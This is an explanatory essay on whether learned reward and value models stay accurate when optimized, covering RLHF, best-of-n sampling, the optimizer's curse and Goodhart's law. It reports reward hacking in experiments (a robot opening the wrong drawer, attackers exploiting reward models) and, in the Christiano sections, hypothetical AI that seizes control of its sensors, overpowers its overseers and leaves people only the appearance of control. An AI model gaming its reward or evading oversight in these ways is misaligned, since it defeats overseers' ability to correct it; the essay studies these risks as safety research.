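# Adversarial robustness of learned value models as a condition for optimizing them

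## What a learned value model is and what it means to optimize one

A learned value model is trained on human judgements or behaviour to score outcomes, plans or actions by how good people would find them. Engineers use such models when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. For example, most people can tell a good summary of a news story from a bad one, but no one has a rule for doing so. An AI system can use the model to search for options that score highly. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that this is safe only if the scores stay accurate for the options the search finds, a property called adversarial robustness, and that current value models lack it.

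Suppose a woman asks an assistant to set up a meeting with a colleague for Tuesday. One assistant works out that she wants an hour on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, checks both calendars and sends the invitation. Another runs her affairs according to its model of what she wants from life. It might book the meeting, or it might conclude that the project behind the meeting is making her miserable, decline on her behalf and start looking for a different job for her. The second assistant helps her much more than the first if its model is right, but she may not discover an error in the model for months.

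### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* places ambitious and narrow value learning at opposite ends of a spectrum. Ambitious value learning means learning a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough that the AI could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Such an AI might spend months or years on subgoals very different from any she would have chosen. Narrow value learning means learning the subgoals and instrumental values (things people want as a means to something else) that she is pursuing now. A narrow learner may fix her mistakes, but only those she would recognise as mistakes.

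Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. It requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. It also requires answers to radically unfamiliar questions, such as those about population ethics and unforeseen technologies. He sees no clear way to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looks tractable, but the obvious objection is that it leaves much of the AI's ability unused. A clever enough AI could make far better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use them.

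Christiano replies that people have many instrumental goals that are clear enough for an AI to pursue with great ingenuity, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, acquiring resources and understanding the world better. An AI could serve these goals without settling any deep question about value, and could keep asking its users for guidance as conditions change. His reply depends on the AI learning robust formulations of ideas like "meaningful control", as he acknowledges. Narrow learning reduces what the value model must get right, but an AI that applies all its ingenuity to a learned notion of control is still strongly optimizing a learned score.

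Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defines narrow value learning differently, as value learning that produces the behaviour people want within some domain, with no guarantee outside it. Systems can then be more or less narrow. For example, a model of what someone likes to eat is narrower than one that helps with her life goals. A system that merely copies a person's actions also counts as narrow value learning, even if it contains no explicit account of what she wants. Such a system has no score to optimize, so the question of robustness under optimization does not arise for it in the same form.

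Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* is more exact than Christiano's. In it, the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximizes that function's expected value. A utility function assigns a number to every way things could go. Shah assumes unlimited data and computing power so that he can ask whether the right function can even be defined. He lists practical problems that this assumption hides, including that a learned function may become invalid when circumstances change. Adversarial robustness is another of these hidden problems, and any AI that is actually built would have to face them.

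### Training a reward model from comparisons

Most learned value models in use today are reward models, which are much nearer the narrow end. They come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model.

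The preferences are usually comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and marked which was better. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and the researchers threw out pairs the person could not compare. For language models, a person compares two answers to the same question.

To turn choices into scores, developers assume a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

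P(person prefers A) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. If a value model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, for example, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers A.

Training compares that prediction with what the person chose. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

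loss = −log P(the chosen answer wins)

with natural logarithms. If the person did choose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If she chose B, the model had given her choice a probability of only 0.18, and the loss is about 1.70. Each example raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the choice: 0.18 when it was right about A, 0.82 when it was wrong.

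In *Lecture 2* of his course on the method, Lambert derives this loss from the probability formula and points out that only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 2.0 therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good, and a reward model can rank two terrible answers correctly without indicating that both are terrible. The comparisons also directly constrain only the scores of answers that people saw. The scores of all other answers depend on how the network generalizes.

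Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give an early large example in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They took a language model already trained to write summaries, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained it with the loss above to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They published a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons. The human judgements were noisy, so even an excellent reward model could not have predicted every choice. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

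Developers now use several relatives of this design. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, where an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. A language model can also act as the judge, with written instructions in place of a trained scoring layer. And much recent training takes its reward from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, in which case no learned value model is involved at all. As Lambert notes, RLHF is now one part of a longer process. (The "value function" of reinforcement learning textbooks is something else again: an estimate of how much reward remains to be earned from the present point onwards.)

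### Three ways to optimize a score

The simplest way to get a high score from a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the system behaves like the original language model. As n grows, the score of the returned answer rises and the system's behaviour moves further from the original model's.

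The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become than it was under the old policy, and average the result. The unit is the nat. Many papers state that best-of-n sampling produces a divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 this comes to 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.4 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. The answers that come out are, on a geometric average, about 4 times likelier than before in the first case and about 370 times likelier in the second. Increasing the number of samples a hundredfold adds only about 4.5 nats, because the formula grows with the logarithm of n.

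Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula, which the literature had assumed was exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each half the time. The better answer can at most double in probability, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. For real language models the formula is often close, because the model seldom produces the same answer twice among the n samples. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which for n = 1,000 and a δ of one in a billion is 0.002 nats.

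Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = score − β · log(new probability / old probability)

On average the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so β controls how strongly moving away is penalized. The best policy under this rule multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the invented scores from before, and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the best policy at β = 1 gives A 82% of the time. Halving β raises that to 95%. As β falls towards zero, the policy settles entirely on the answer with the highest reward model score.

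After this training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate examples.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both move a policy away from its starting point, so researchers compare them at equal distance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) matches reinforcement learning limited to Δ nats with best-of-n where n = e^Δ, so 5 nats corresponds to about 148 samples. The match is a rough guide to optimization pressure, but the two methods are not interchangeable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized a proxy and tracked a separate "gold" score that stood in for true value. The gold score followed a differently shaped curve under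 each method.

Explicit search over plans needs no change to the policy. The system proposes steps, predicts where they lead, scores the results and extends the promising lines. When the search is over chains of reasoning, it can use a process reward model to cut off low-scoring branches. An assistant that chooses among 20 options at each of 10 steps faces about ten trillion plans, and pruning lets it search them while scoring only a small fraction. A machine that searches in this way for the outcome its value model rates highest is a goal-directed agent. An approval-directed agent instead takes the action that its overseer, the person or process whose judgement guides it, would rate highest on reflection.

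All these methods keep the value model separate from whatever optimizes it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?" and count it as an advantage that developers can plug a more capable agent into the same setup. The drawback is that the search can get stronger while the value model gets no more accurate.

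### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

A value model's accuracy depends on the inputs it is tested on. An adversarial example is an input that a person or an algorithm has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make an image classifier give the wrong label. For a reward model, an adversarial example might be an answer that scores very well but that people would find useless.

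Write r(x) for the proxy score of a plan x and v(x) for its true value, on the same scale. Then

average-case error = the mean of |r(x) − v(x)| over plans drawn from some ordinary source

worst-case error = the largest |r(x) − v(x)| over every plan in some permitted set

A model's average error and worst-case error can be very different. If a model scores a million plans, gets 999,999 exactly right, and rates the last one 10 points too high, its average error is 0.00001 and its worst-case error is 10. The usual test of a reward model, the share of new human comparisons it predicts correctly, measures the average case and would almost certainly miss the overrated plan, while a search for the highest score may select it.

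Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that machines can learn people's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They describe machine learning's vulnerability to adversarially perturbed inputs as relevant to that assumption but not contradictory to it. Whether they are right depends on how much accuracy is sufficient, which depends on the optimizer. Beirami and colleagues give an exact expression for the probabilities under best-of-n sampling, which implies that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was before. The average error on the selected answers is therefore at most n times the ordinary average error. In the example above, if the starting policy draws plans evenly from the million, picking the best of 10 can raise the average error to at most 0.0001, and picking the best of 1,000 to at most 0.01. This bound does not apply to a search that scores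 all million plans, so only the worst-case error limits how wrong its choice can be.

The penalty in reinforcement learning serves a similar purpose. Stiennon and colleagues included it partly to stop the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on, where a good average score on human comparisons is informative.

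## The argument that optimizing a value model finds its errors

The case against optimizing a learned value model has five premises:

1. The value model makes errors on inputs unlike its training data.
2. Some of those errors are large overestimates, meaning that the model gives a high score to something bad.
3. The agent can bring about situations that the model overestimates.
4. A search for high scores favours those situations.
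5. The result is harmful, and not just useless.

If all five hold, a stronger search can produce a worse outcome with the same value model. But any of them could fail. For example, the model's errors might be small, might occur only on inputs that no plan could produce, or might favour only harmless nonsense.

### Christiano's unaligned benchmark

In March 2018 Christiano described an AI design that he considered plausible, powerful and unsafe. He called it a benchmark because he thought alignment researchers had to build a safe design that was nearly as capable, or competition would push developers towards the unsafe one.

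The design has three parts, which developers train in parallel. The first is a generative model, which learns from the AI's past actions and observations to predict what the AI would observe after a given action. The second is a reward function, which learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. Developers show people the sequences the system rates most promising, so the feedback is concentrated on the kinds of sequences the search is moving toward.

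The third part is a policy and a value function, trained roughly as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The policy suggests actions, and the value function estimates how well things will go from a given point. A tree search uses both to explore many continuations, while the generative model predicts the observations and the reward function scores them. The policy then learns to suggest the action the search found best, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate. When the AI acts, it runs this search again to choose each action. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks such a system might decisively outcompete humans.

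He saw two main dangers. The first is that people will not understand why a capable AI takes each action, so they can score only how the predicted consequences look, and these can look good without being good. The second is that the policy and value function may acquire goals that fit the training data but diverge from it later.

The five premises spell out another risk that Christiano described, which involves both robustness and the choice of goal. The reward function may be accurate on all its training data and still give a very high value to some bad outcomes absent from that data. Adversarial examples suggested to him that networks often behave strangely on unfamiliar inputs. Presumably some of those inputs would get unusually high scores and others unusually low ones.

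Reaching those inputs is dangerous in itself. The reward function scores sequences of observations, such as camera footage. Ordinary events produce ordinary footage, so to get a very strange sequence, an agent has to determine what its sensors record, which requires control over its surroundings. Even if the misjudged inputs are on average no worse than random ones, those the agent can reach will tend to come from situations in which it has already gained a lot of influence.

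According to Christiano, this danger is serious only if the reward function is really hard to fix, because developers can ask people to score the problematic observations and add the scores to the training data. If that doesn't fix it, developers might instead keep making it harder for the system to alter its observations. Each obstacle would block an easy and fairly harmless way to do this, and eventually the only way left might be to overpower the people in charge.

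### Errors away from the training data

Developers use reward models almost exactly as the first premise describes. They fit the model to comparisons of answers generated by the starting policy, then use it to score a policy that moves further from the starting one with each round of training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as this kind of distribution shift and shows that the resulting estimate is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the fitted model would not converge to the right parameters for the new policy.

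Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) give good evidence, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, that some of the errors are large overestimates. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack reward models. The attacker's reward was highest for answers that the target model scored above the starting policy's average and a second reward model scored very low. An answer that two reward models score so differently is probably unlike the training data and probably bad.

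In one set of experiments, the researchers used a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true value. They counted an attack as a strict success if the answer scored above average on the target model and about two standard deviations below average on the gold one. The attacker achieved this on every test prompt. The researchers also attacked three leading reward models of the time, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time under a looser standard, which only required the target model to give a higher score to an answer that human or AI judges thought was worse.

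These errors were hard to see in ordinary use. Among the starting policy's answers, disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality, with a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score. Among the attacker's answers the correlation was −0.70, so the answers on which the models disagreed most were usually the worst.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason to expect such flaws to persist. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, he argued that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, never produces exactly the function developers want. The result mostly fits but has "weird squiggles", by which he meant inputs that look typical but break the intended behaviour. He expected a powerful intelligence to be able to find them and doubted that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove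 them. He added that any output that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random output, so a system under strong optimization keeps producing inputs that its training did not cover.

Christiano agreed that a model can do badly on unfamiliar inputs. He answered that developers can train on the inputs the system is producing, and repeat this as those inputs change. A low failure rate is then tolerable, except when a failure disables the process meant to correct it. For those cases he hoped a model could keep a very wide margin around anything irreversible, which may be much easier than matching human judgement exactly. Another participant objected that an AI doing something as consequential as preventing a nuclear war cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, bounded part of its work. A single flaw would also tend to affect many of its decisions at once.

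They therefore disagreed mostly about whether the problem could be fixed. Christiano thought there was a better than one in three chance that alignment has a solution that keeps working as AI systems grow. He read Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that no such solution exists.

### What the search reaches and what it prefers

How easily a system can reach its value model's errors depends on what the model scores. A language model writes the text that its reward model reads, so every error that some string of text can trigger is within reach, at least in principle. An agent that acts in the world has to change the world, or its sensors, first. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an undated essay on a personal blog, gives a simple formula for this:

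observed reward = intended reward + tampering term

The agent's behaviour determines which values of the tampering term it can reach. An agent that learns a new skill may reach new errors in an unchanged value model, so a developer cannot list the dangerous inputs once and for all. According to the blog essay, one common kind of robustness is also insufficient, because a policy that performs well when an adversary corrupts its reward in the worst possible way may still seek out corruption that raises its reward.

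A search that returns the single highest-scoring plan will choose an error only if the error scores higher than every good option. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning can amplify an error even when a good option scores as high or higher.

Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned reward model, Robometer, took eight camera frames from each attempt and estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer by mistake in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer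 failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, Robometer training also raised wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's old probability by e^(score/β). Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Most of the robot's failures were attempts that achieved very little, and Robometer gave them low scores. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scored much higher. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings, even though Robometer scored the wrong drawer no higher than the right one.

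Luo and colleagues then applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, they used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the decoy more often. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

A developer could easily have missed all this. In the drawer task, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone the figure was 54%, little better than chance, but these were a minority of failures, so the overall figure was still high. The robot's success rate also rose throughout, as a developer would hope.

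### Useless results and harmful ones

Most of the errors that researchers have found in reward models lead to useless results. Using a trained attacker, Bukharin and colleagues found that popular reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. A developer would notice a chatbot that does little but apologize, and could stop the training run.

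FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made the same point about its own warnings in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It acknowledged that most adversarial examples look like incompetence. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination, −10 for crashing and, by mistake, +3 for circling the block when there are certain stickers on the road signs. The car will waste its passengers' time but will not crash, because the error does not increase the reward for crashing.

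The drawer experiment comes closer to showing harm. A robot that opens the wrong drawer is acting competently on the wrong object, and the harm depends on what the object is. Christiano's argument about observations gives a more general reason to expect harm. If the agent has to take control of its surroundings before it can reach the overestimated input, then taking control does the damage, even if the input itself is meaningless.

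This argument is plausible for agents that make long plans and can affect what their value model sees. It is weak for a language model whose reward model reads one answer at a time, because the language model can reach the reward model's errors just by writing odd text. The fifth premise therefore has the least experimental support, and how likely it is to hold depends on how much the agent can do.

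### Models that train or check other models

FAR.AI replied to the point about incompetence that exploiting a value model can be dangerous even if the value model does nothing dangerous itself. Most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on "helper" systems that train or check it. If the main system exploits a flaw in a helper, the main system may end up pursuing the wrong goals, and it is the more capable of the two. On this view, a value model is one kind of helper, and the argument about its errors applies to all helpers.

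FAR.AI rated the danger by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive is to do so. Ability depends on computing resources and on how much the main system can find out about the helper. Incentive depends mostly on whether training uses the helper's output as the reward. If training rewards a high score, ordinary gradient descent can find the helper's mistakes even if the main system doesn't intend to deceive.

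*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the ratings below for five families of methods. It labels these 2023 ratings subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
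| Imitation learning (the system copies human demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (copies of an imitation-trained model work on a problem together, and a new model learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools (helpers that only test or inspect the system) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning scores well because the system is trained only to match its demonstrations and has little to gain from fooling anyone, but its performance levels off at roughly human level. In iterated distillation and amplification, the model asks questions of its own copies, so it has a reason to avoid questions they would get wrong. But it also has information about its own weaknesses, so FAR.AI rated its ability to exploit the copies as high. Auditing tools give no training signal, but developers still apply some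 optimization pressure when they use the results to decide whether to adjust the training and try again. After enough attempts, they may have selected a system that passes the audit without having the property the audit was meant to detect.

FAR.AI also estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness relative to the arrival of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). It gave a 20% chance that they would solve it before then, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. These are also subjective probabilities from March 2023, based partly on FAR.AI's success in beating superhuman Go programs.

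Adversarial robustness would count as "solved" if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could permanently trick an AI into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. Even by this low standard, FAR.AI thought it more likely than not that the first transformative systems would have exploitable helper systems, so it was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that keep working when some of their parts are vulnerable.

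### Three problems with different remedies

People discussing value models often conflate three problems: slightly wrong values, an exploitable model of the right values, and attacks by outsiders. Each can make the proxy score r(x) much higher than the true value v(x), but each needs a different remedy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the first as value fragility, the claim that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be poor by the standards of the other. The usual reason is that two sets of values can agree closely in ordinary situations but differ greatly in extreme ones, which an intense search is much more likely to reach. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy might put them all in machines that simulate pleasant experiences. Its model of happiness could be accurate on every possible input, so a more robust model would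 not help. The mistake was in the choice of goal. The first danger Christiano saw in his benchmark is of this kind, since even a perfect model of human approval gives a high score to things that only look good.

Carlsmith is not sure that value fragility is true in general. For example, an AI that maximizes paperclips will fully satisfy someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist. He also finds it much less clear that an AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty would diverge radically from one with the correct ideas, unless the optimization was extreme. An agent that cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards may also leave them with much of what they value.

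In the second problem, the goal is right but the model of it is faulty. Everyone agrees which drawer is the middle one, and the people who trained Robometer never wanted a robot to open the upper one instead. Better training data or a better model can help, because there is a correct answer to learn.

The third problem is attack by outsiders, such as someone who puts stickers on a road sign to confuse a self-driving car. The attacker has different aims from the system, and developers can limit who gets access to the system. FAR.AI thought that protecting an AI from outsiders during its development would be difficult but possible, if necessary by training it on a network with no outside connection. Isolation cannot protect a value model from the agent it is training, because the value model has to receive the agent's outputs to score them.

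### Whether narrow goals escape

Christiano based his hope for narrow value learning on clear instrumental goals, such as keeping people in effective control of their AI systems. In his Arbital essay he also hoped that an AI could learn enough about a person's preferences to remove ordinary mistakes from her deliberations, without needing to know what she would conclude.

In 2018 he argued that human control would not work as the goal in his benchmark, because it is very hard to tell whether people are really in control of a complicated situation. A reward function can at best detect whether they appear to be in control and feel that they are. It cannot easily establish whether their information is accurate, or whether anyone is faithfully carrying out their instructions. A strong search will exploit even a small gap between real and apparent control. The AI would give people the appearance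 of control and keep real control for itself, because real control helps it produce appealing observations later.

Developers might try to close the gap by looking ahead to when people try to use their control and checking whether they get what they want. The AI would then need to know what people want, which the narrower goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

The two essays are compatible. The earlier one relies on a robust formulation of control, and the later one describes what would happen if the AI had a strong search but only a learned score for how controlled things look. Christiano's hope for narrow goals therefore depends on robustness that his benchmark lacks.

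The drawer experiment supports this on a small scale. Opening the middle drawer is a very narrow goal, but the reward model still had an error that training amplified. A narrow goal does not reduce the number of situations the agent can create. Limiting what the agent can do is a separate safeguard. A scheduling assistant that can only read calendars and send invitations has few ways to produce a situation that its value model misjudges. If it can also browse the web, run code and message strangers, it has many more, even if its goal is still to book a meeting.

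### How robust is robust enough

Nobody needs a value model that is accurate on every conceivable input. What matters is the inputs that a particular optimizer will select. For any way of choosing plans, the average true value is the average proxy score minus the average overestimate, r(x) − v(x). It follows that

gain in true value = gain in proxy score − growth in the average overestimate

Optimization helps on average only while the score rises faster than the overestimate. A value model can therefore count as robust enough for a given optimizer and set of reachable plans if the gain in true value stays positive at the optimization pressure in use, and the optimizer almost never selects a plan that does irreversible harm. The second condition is necessary because the average can be good despite a rare disaster, and a disaster that stops further feedback can't be corrected later.

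By this definition, a reward model can be robust enough for one optimizer and not for another. Bukharin and colleagues compared their attacker with a policy trained against the target reward model for three times as long as was useful. On test prompts, only about 1% of that policy's answers met the strict standard for an exploit, while all of the attacker's did. The reward model contained severe errors that ordinary training seldom found. The attacker had help from a second reward model, and it is an open question whether a much more capable optimizer would find the same errors without it.

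This also affects how developers should test a value model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out, the model also has to stay reliable in the regions that optimization "will actively seek out". For some cases, Luo and colleagues offer a test that can be run before any training. They check whether the reward model scores a known type of failure above the outcomes it could replace, and this predicted correctly in all nine studies where they tried it. But the test uses only attempts by the starting policy, so it cannot detect a failure that this policy never produces. The failures in Christiano's benchmark are of that kind, because they become possible only once the agent has gained enough influence. To find them in advance, developers would need to run a search at least as strong as the one they intend to use, in a setting where it can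 do no damage.

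## How rare or small errors turn into large losses

Write e(x) for a value model's error on a plan x, the difference between its score r(x) and the true value v(x). Then

proxy score = true value + error

A search ranks plans by their scores, and each score is the sum of the plan's true value and the value model's error. The highest-scoring plan usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model overestimates it, in proportions that depend on how the errors are distributed. As a result, an agent can gain from searching harder even with a poor value model, and a value model that is almost perfect on average can still lead to disaster.

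### The optimizer's curse

The problem is older than AI. Decision analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen project tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the error on every plan averages zero. Compare the plan with the highest score, "chosen", with the plan of the highest true value, "best". By definition

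r(chosen) ≥ r(best) and v(chosen) ≤ v(best)

The chosen plan has the highest estimated value and the best plan has the highest true value, so e(chosen) ≥ e(best), where e is a plan's estimated value minus its true value. If each plan's error averages zero, e(best) also averages zero, because which plan is truly best does not depend on the errors. So e(chosen) averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors sometimes change the choice. This holds even if the errors are not independent or do not follow a bell curve.

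Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three projects that are each worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that project expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 worthless projects, she would expect about 2.0.

The disappointment shrinks when the projects' true values differ, but more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler reported a mistake in their original simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If each project is worth one standard deviation more than the next, the expected disappointment is 0.54, while the original figure was 0.22. The decision maker still picks the best project 73% of the time.

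Disappointment is different from loss. Someone who expects 3.6 and gets 2.9 has still done well if the alternative was zero.

### Normal errors

Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both normal with mean zero, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_e. Among plans with a given score r, the probability of a true value v is proportional to

e^(−v²/2σ_v²) · e^(−(r−v)²/2σ_e²)

The left factor favours ordinary true values and the right one favours small errors. Completing the square in v gives another normal distribution, with mean

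expected true value = r · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, true value makes up 1/1.25, or 80%, of a plan's score on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 3.62 and is worth about 2.90. The best-scoring of 100,000 scores about 4.91 and is worth about 3.93. The overestimate grows from 0.72 to 0.98, but the true value grows about four times as much. Even if the errors had a standard deviation of 3, true value would make up a tenth of a score on average, and more search would still help a little.

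Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate by this kind of fraction. If the fraction is the same for every plan, shrinking changes the expectations but not the ranking. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which plan is chosen. A plan that scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected true value of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected true value of 1.6.

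Independence is a strong assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped it for the normal case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and the two have covariance c (a measure of how they move together), the real share of a very high score is

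(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, the share is 80%, as before, and no possible value of c brings it below two thirds. The result assumes that true value varies more than the error does. Without that condition, the share can be negative. For example, with a still 1, if the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point.

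Majka and El-Mhamdi also proved that, among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and true value shrinks towards zero even while average true value keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A developer who checked only the top answers might find almost no correlation and wrongly conclude that further search was pointless.

### One bad plan in a million

Now suppose the value model scores ordinary plans exactly right, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution. One plan in a million is a trap, which the model rates far above every ordinary plan but which is actually worth −100. An agent draws n plans independently and takes the one with the highest score.

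If there is a trap among the n plans, the agent takes it. The chance of this is

q = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

Otherwise the agent gets the best of n ordinary plans, whose average value m can be looked up in tables of the normal distribution. So

expected value = (1 − q) · m − 100 · q

| Plans compared | Chance of a trap | Average value of the best ordinary plan | Expected value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
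| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.24 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.85 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.39 | −5.5 |

In the last row, for example, 0.905 × 4.39 is about 4.0, and 0.095 × 100 is about 9.5. The expected value peaks at about 3.2 with a few thousand plans. Past that point, the benefit of searching grows very slowly, while the chance of meeting a trap grows almost in proportion to n.

If the model gives the trap a score of 10, its average error is 110 divided by a million, or 0.00011. In the normal example, the average size of the error was about 0.40, more than 3,000 times larger, yet searching harder always gave better results. Average accuracy is therefore a very poor indicator of which of the two models is safer to optimize.

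These numbers hold only if the agent draws its plans independently from one source. If many of the plans are near-copies, the agent has fewer chances to meet a trap. If the agent instead searches by climbing towards higher scores, as in reinforcement learning, it may reach the trap much sooner than it would by drawing at random. The result also depends on the size of the loss. Going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 would have been worthwhile if the trap had been no worse than about −64.

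Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They describe a rise and then a fall as inevitable, but steady improvement is one of the four patterns their theorem allows. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they used a score that matched true value except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. As n grew, the true value of the selected answer rose and then fell.

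The theorem is stated too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true value. Suppose that an answer is good (worth 1) if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless (0) otherwise. The highest-scoring of 3 answers is then good 61% of the time, the highest-scoring of 50 only 5% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. As the number of answers grows, the average true value of the one selected is guaranteed to change direction at most once only if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises. In general, a developer who sees true value rise or fall cannot be sure that the trend will continue.

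### Light and heavy tails

The trap is a crude version of an error with a heavy tail. The tail of a distribution is the probability of values beyond some far-off point. An error X has a heavy tail if

e^(tx) · P(X > x)

grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. In words, extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise the tail is light. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. An error that follows the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws, and 1,000 once in a billion.

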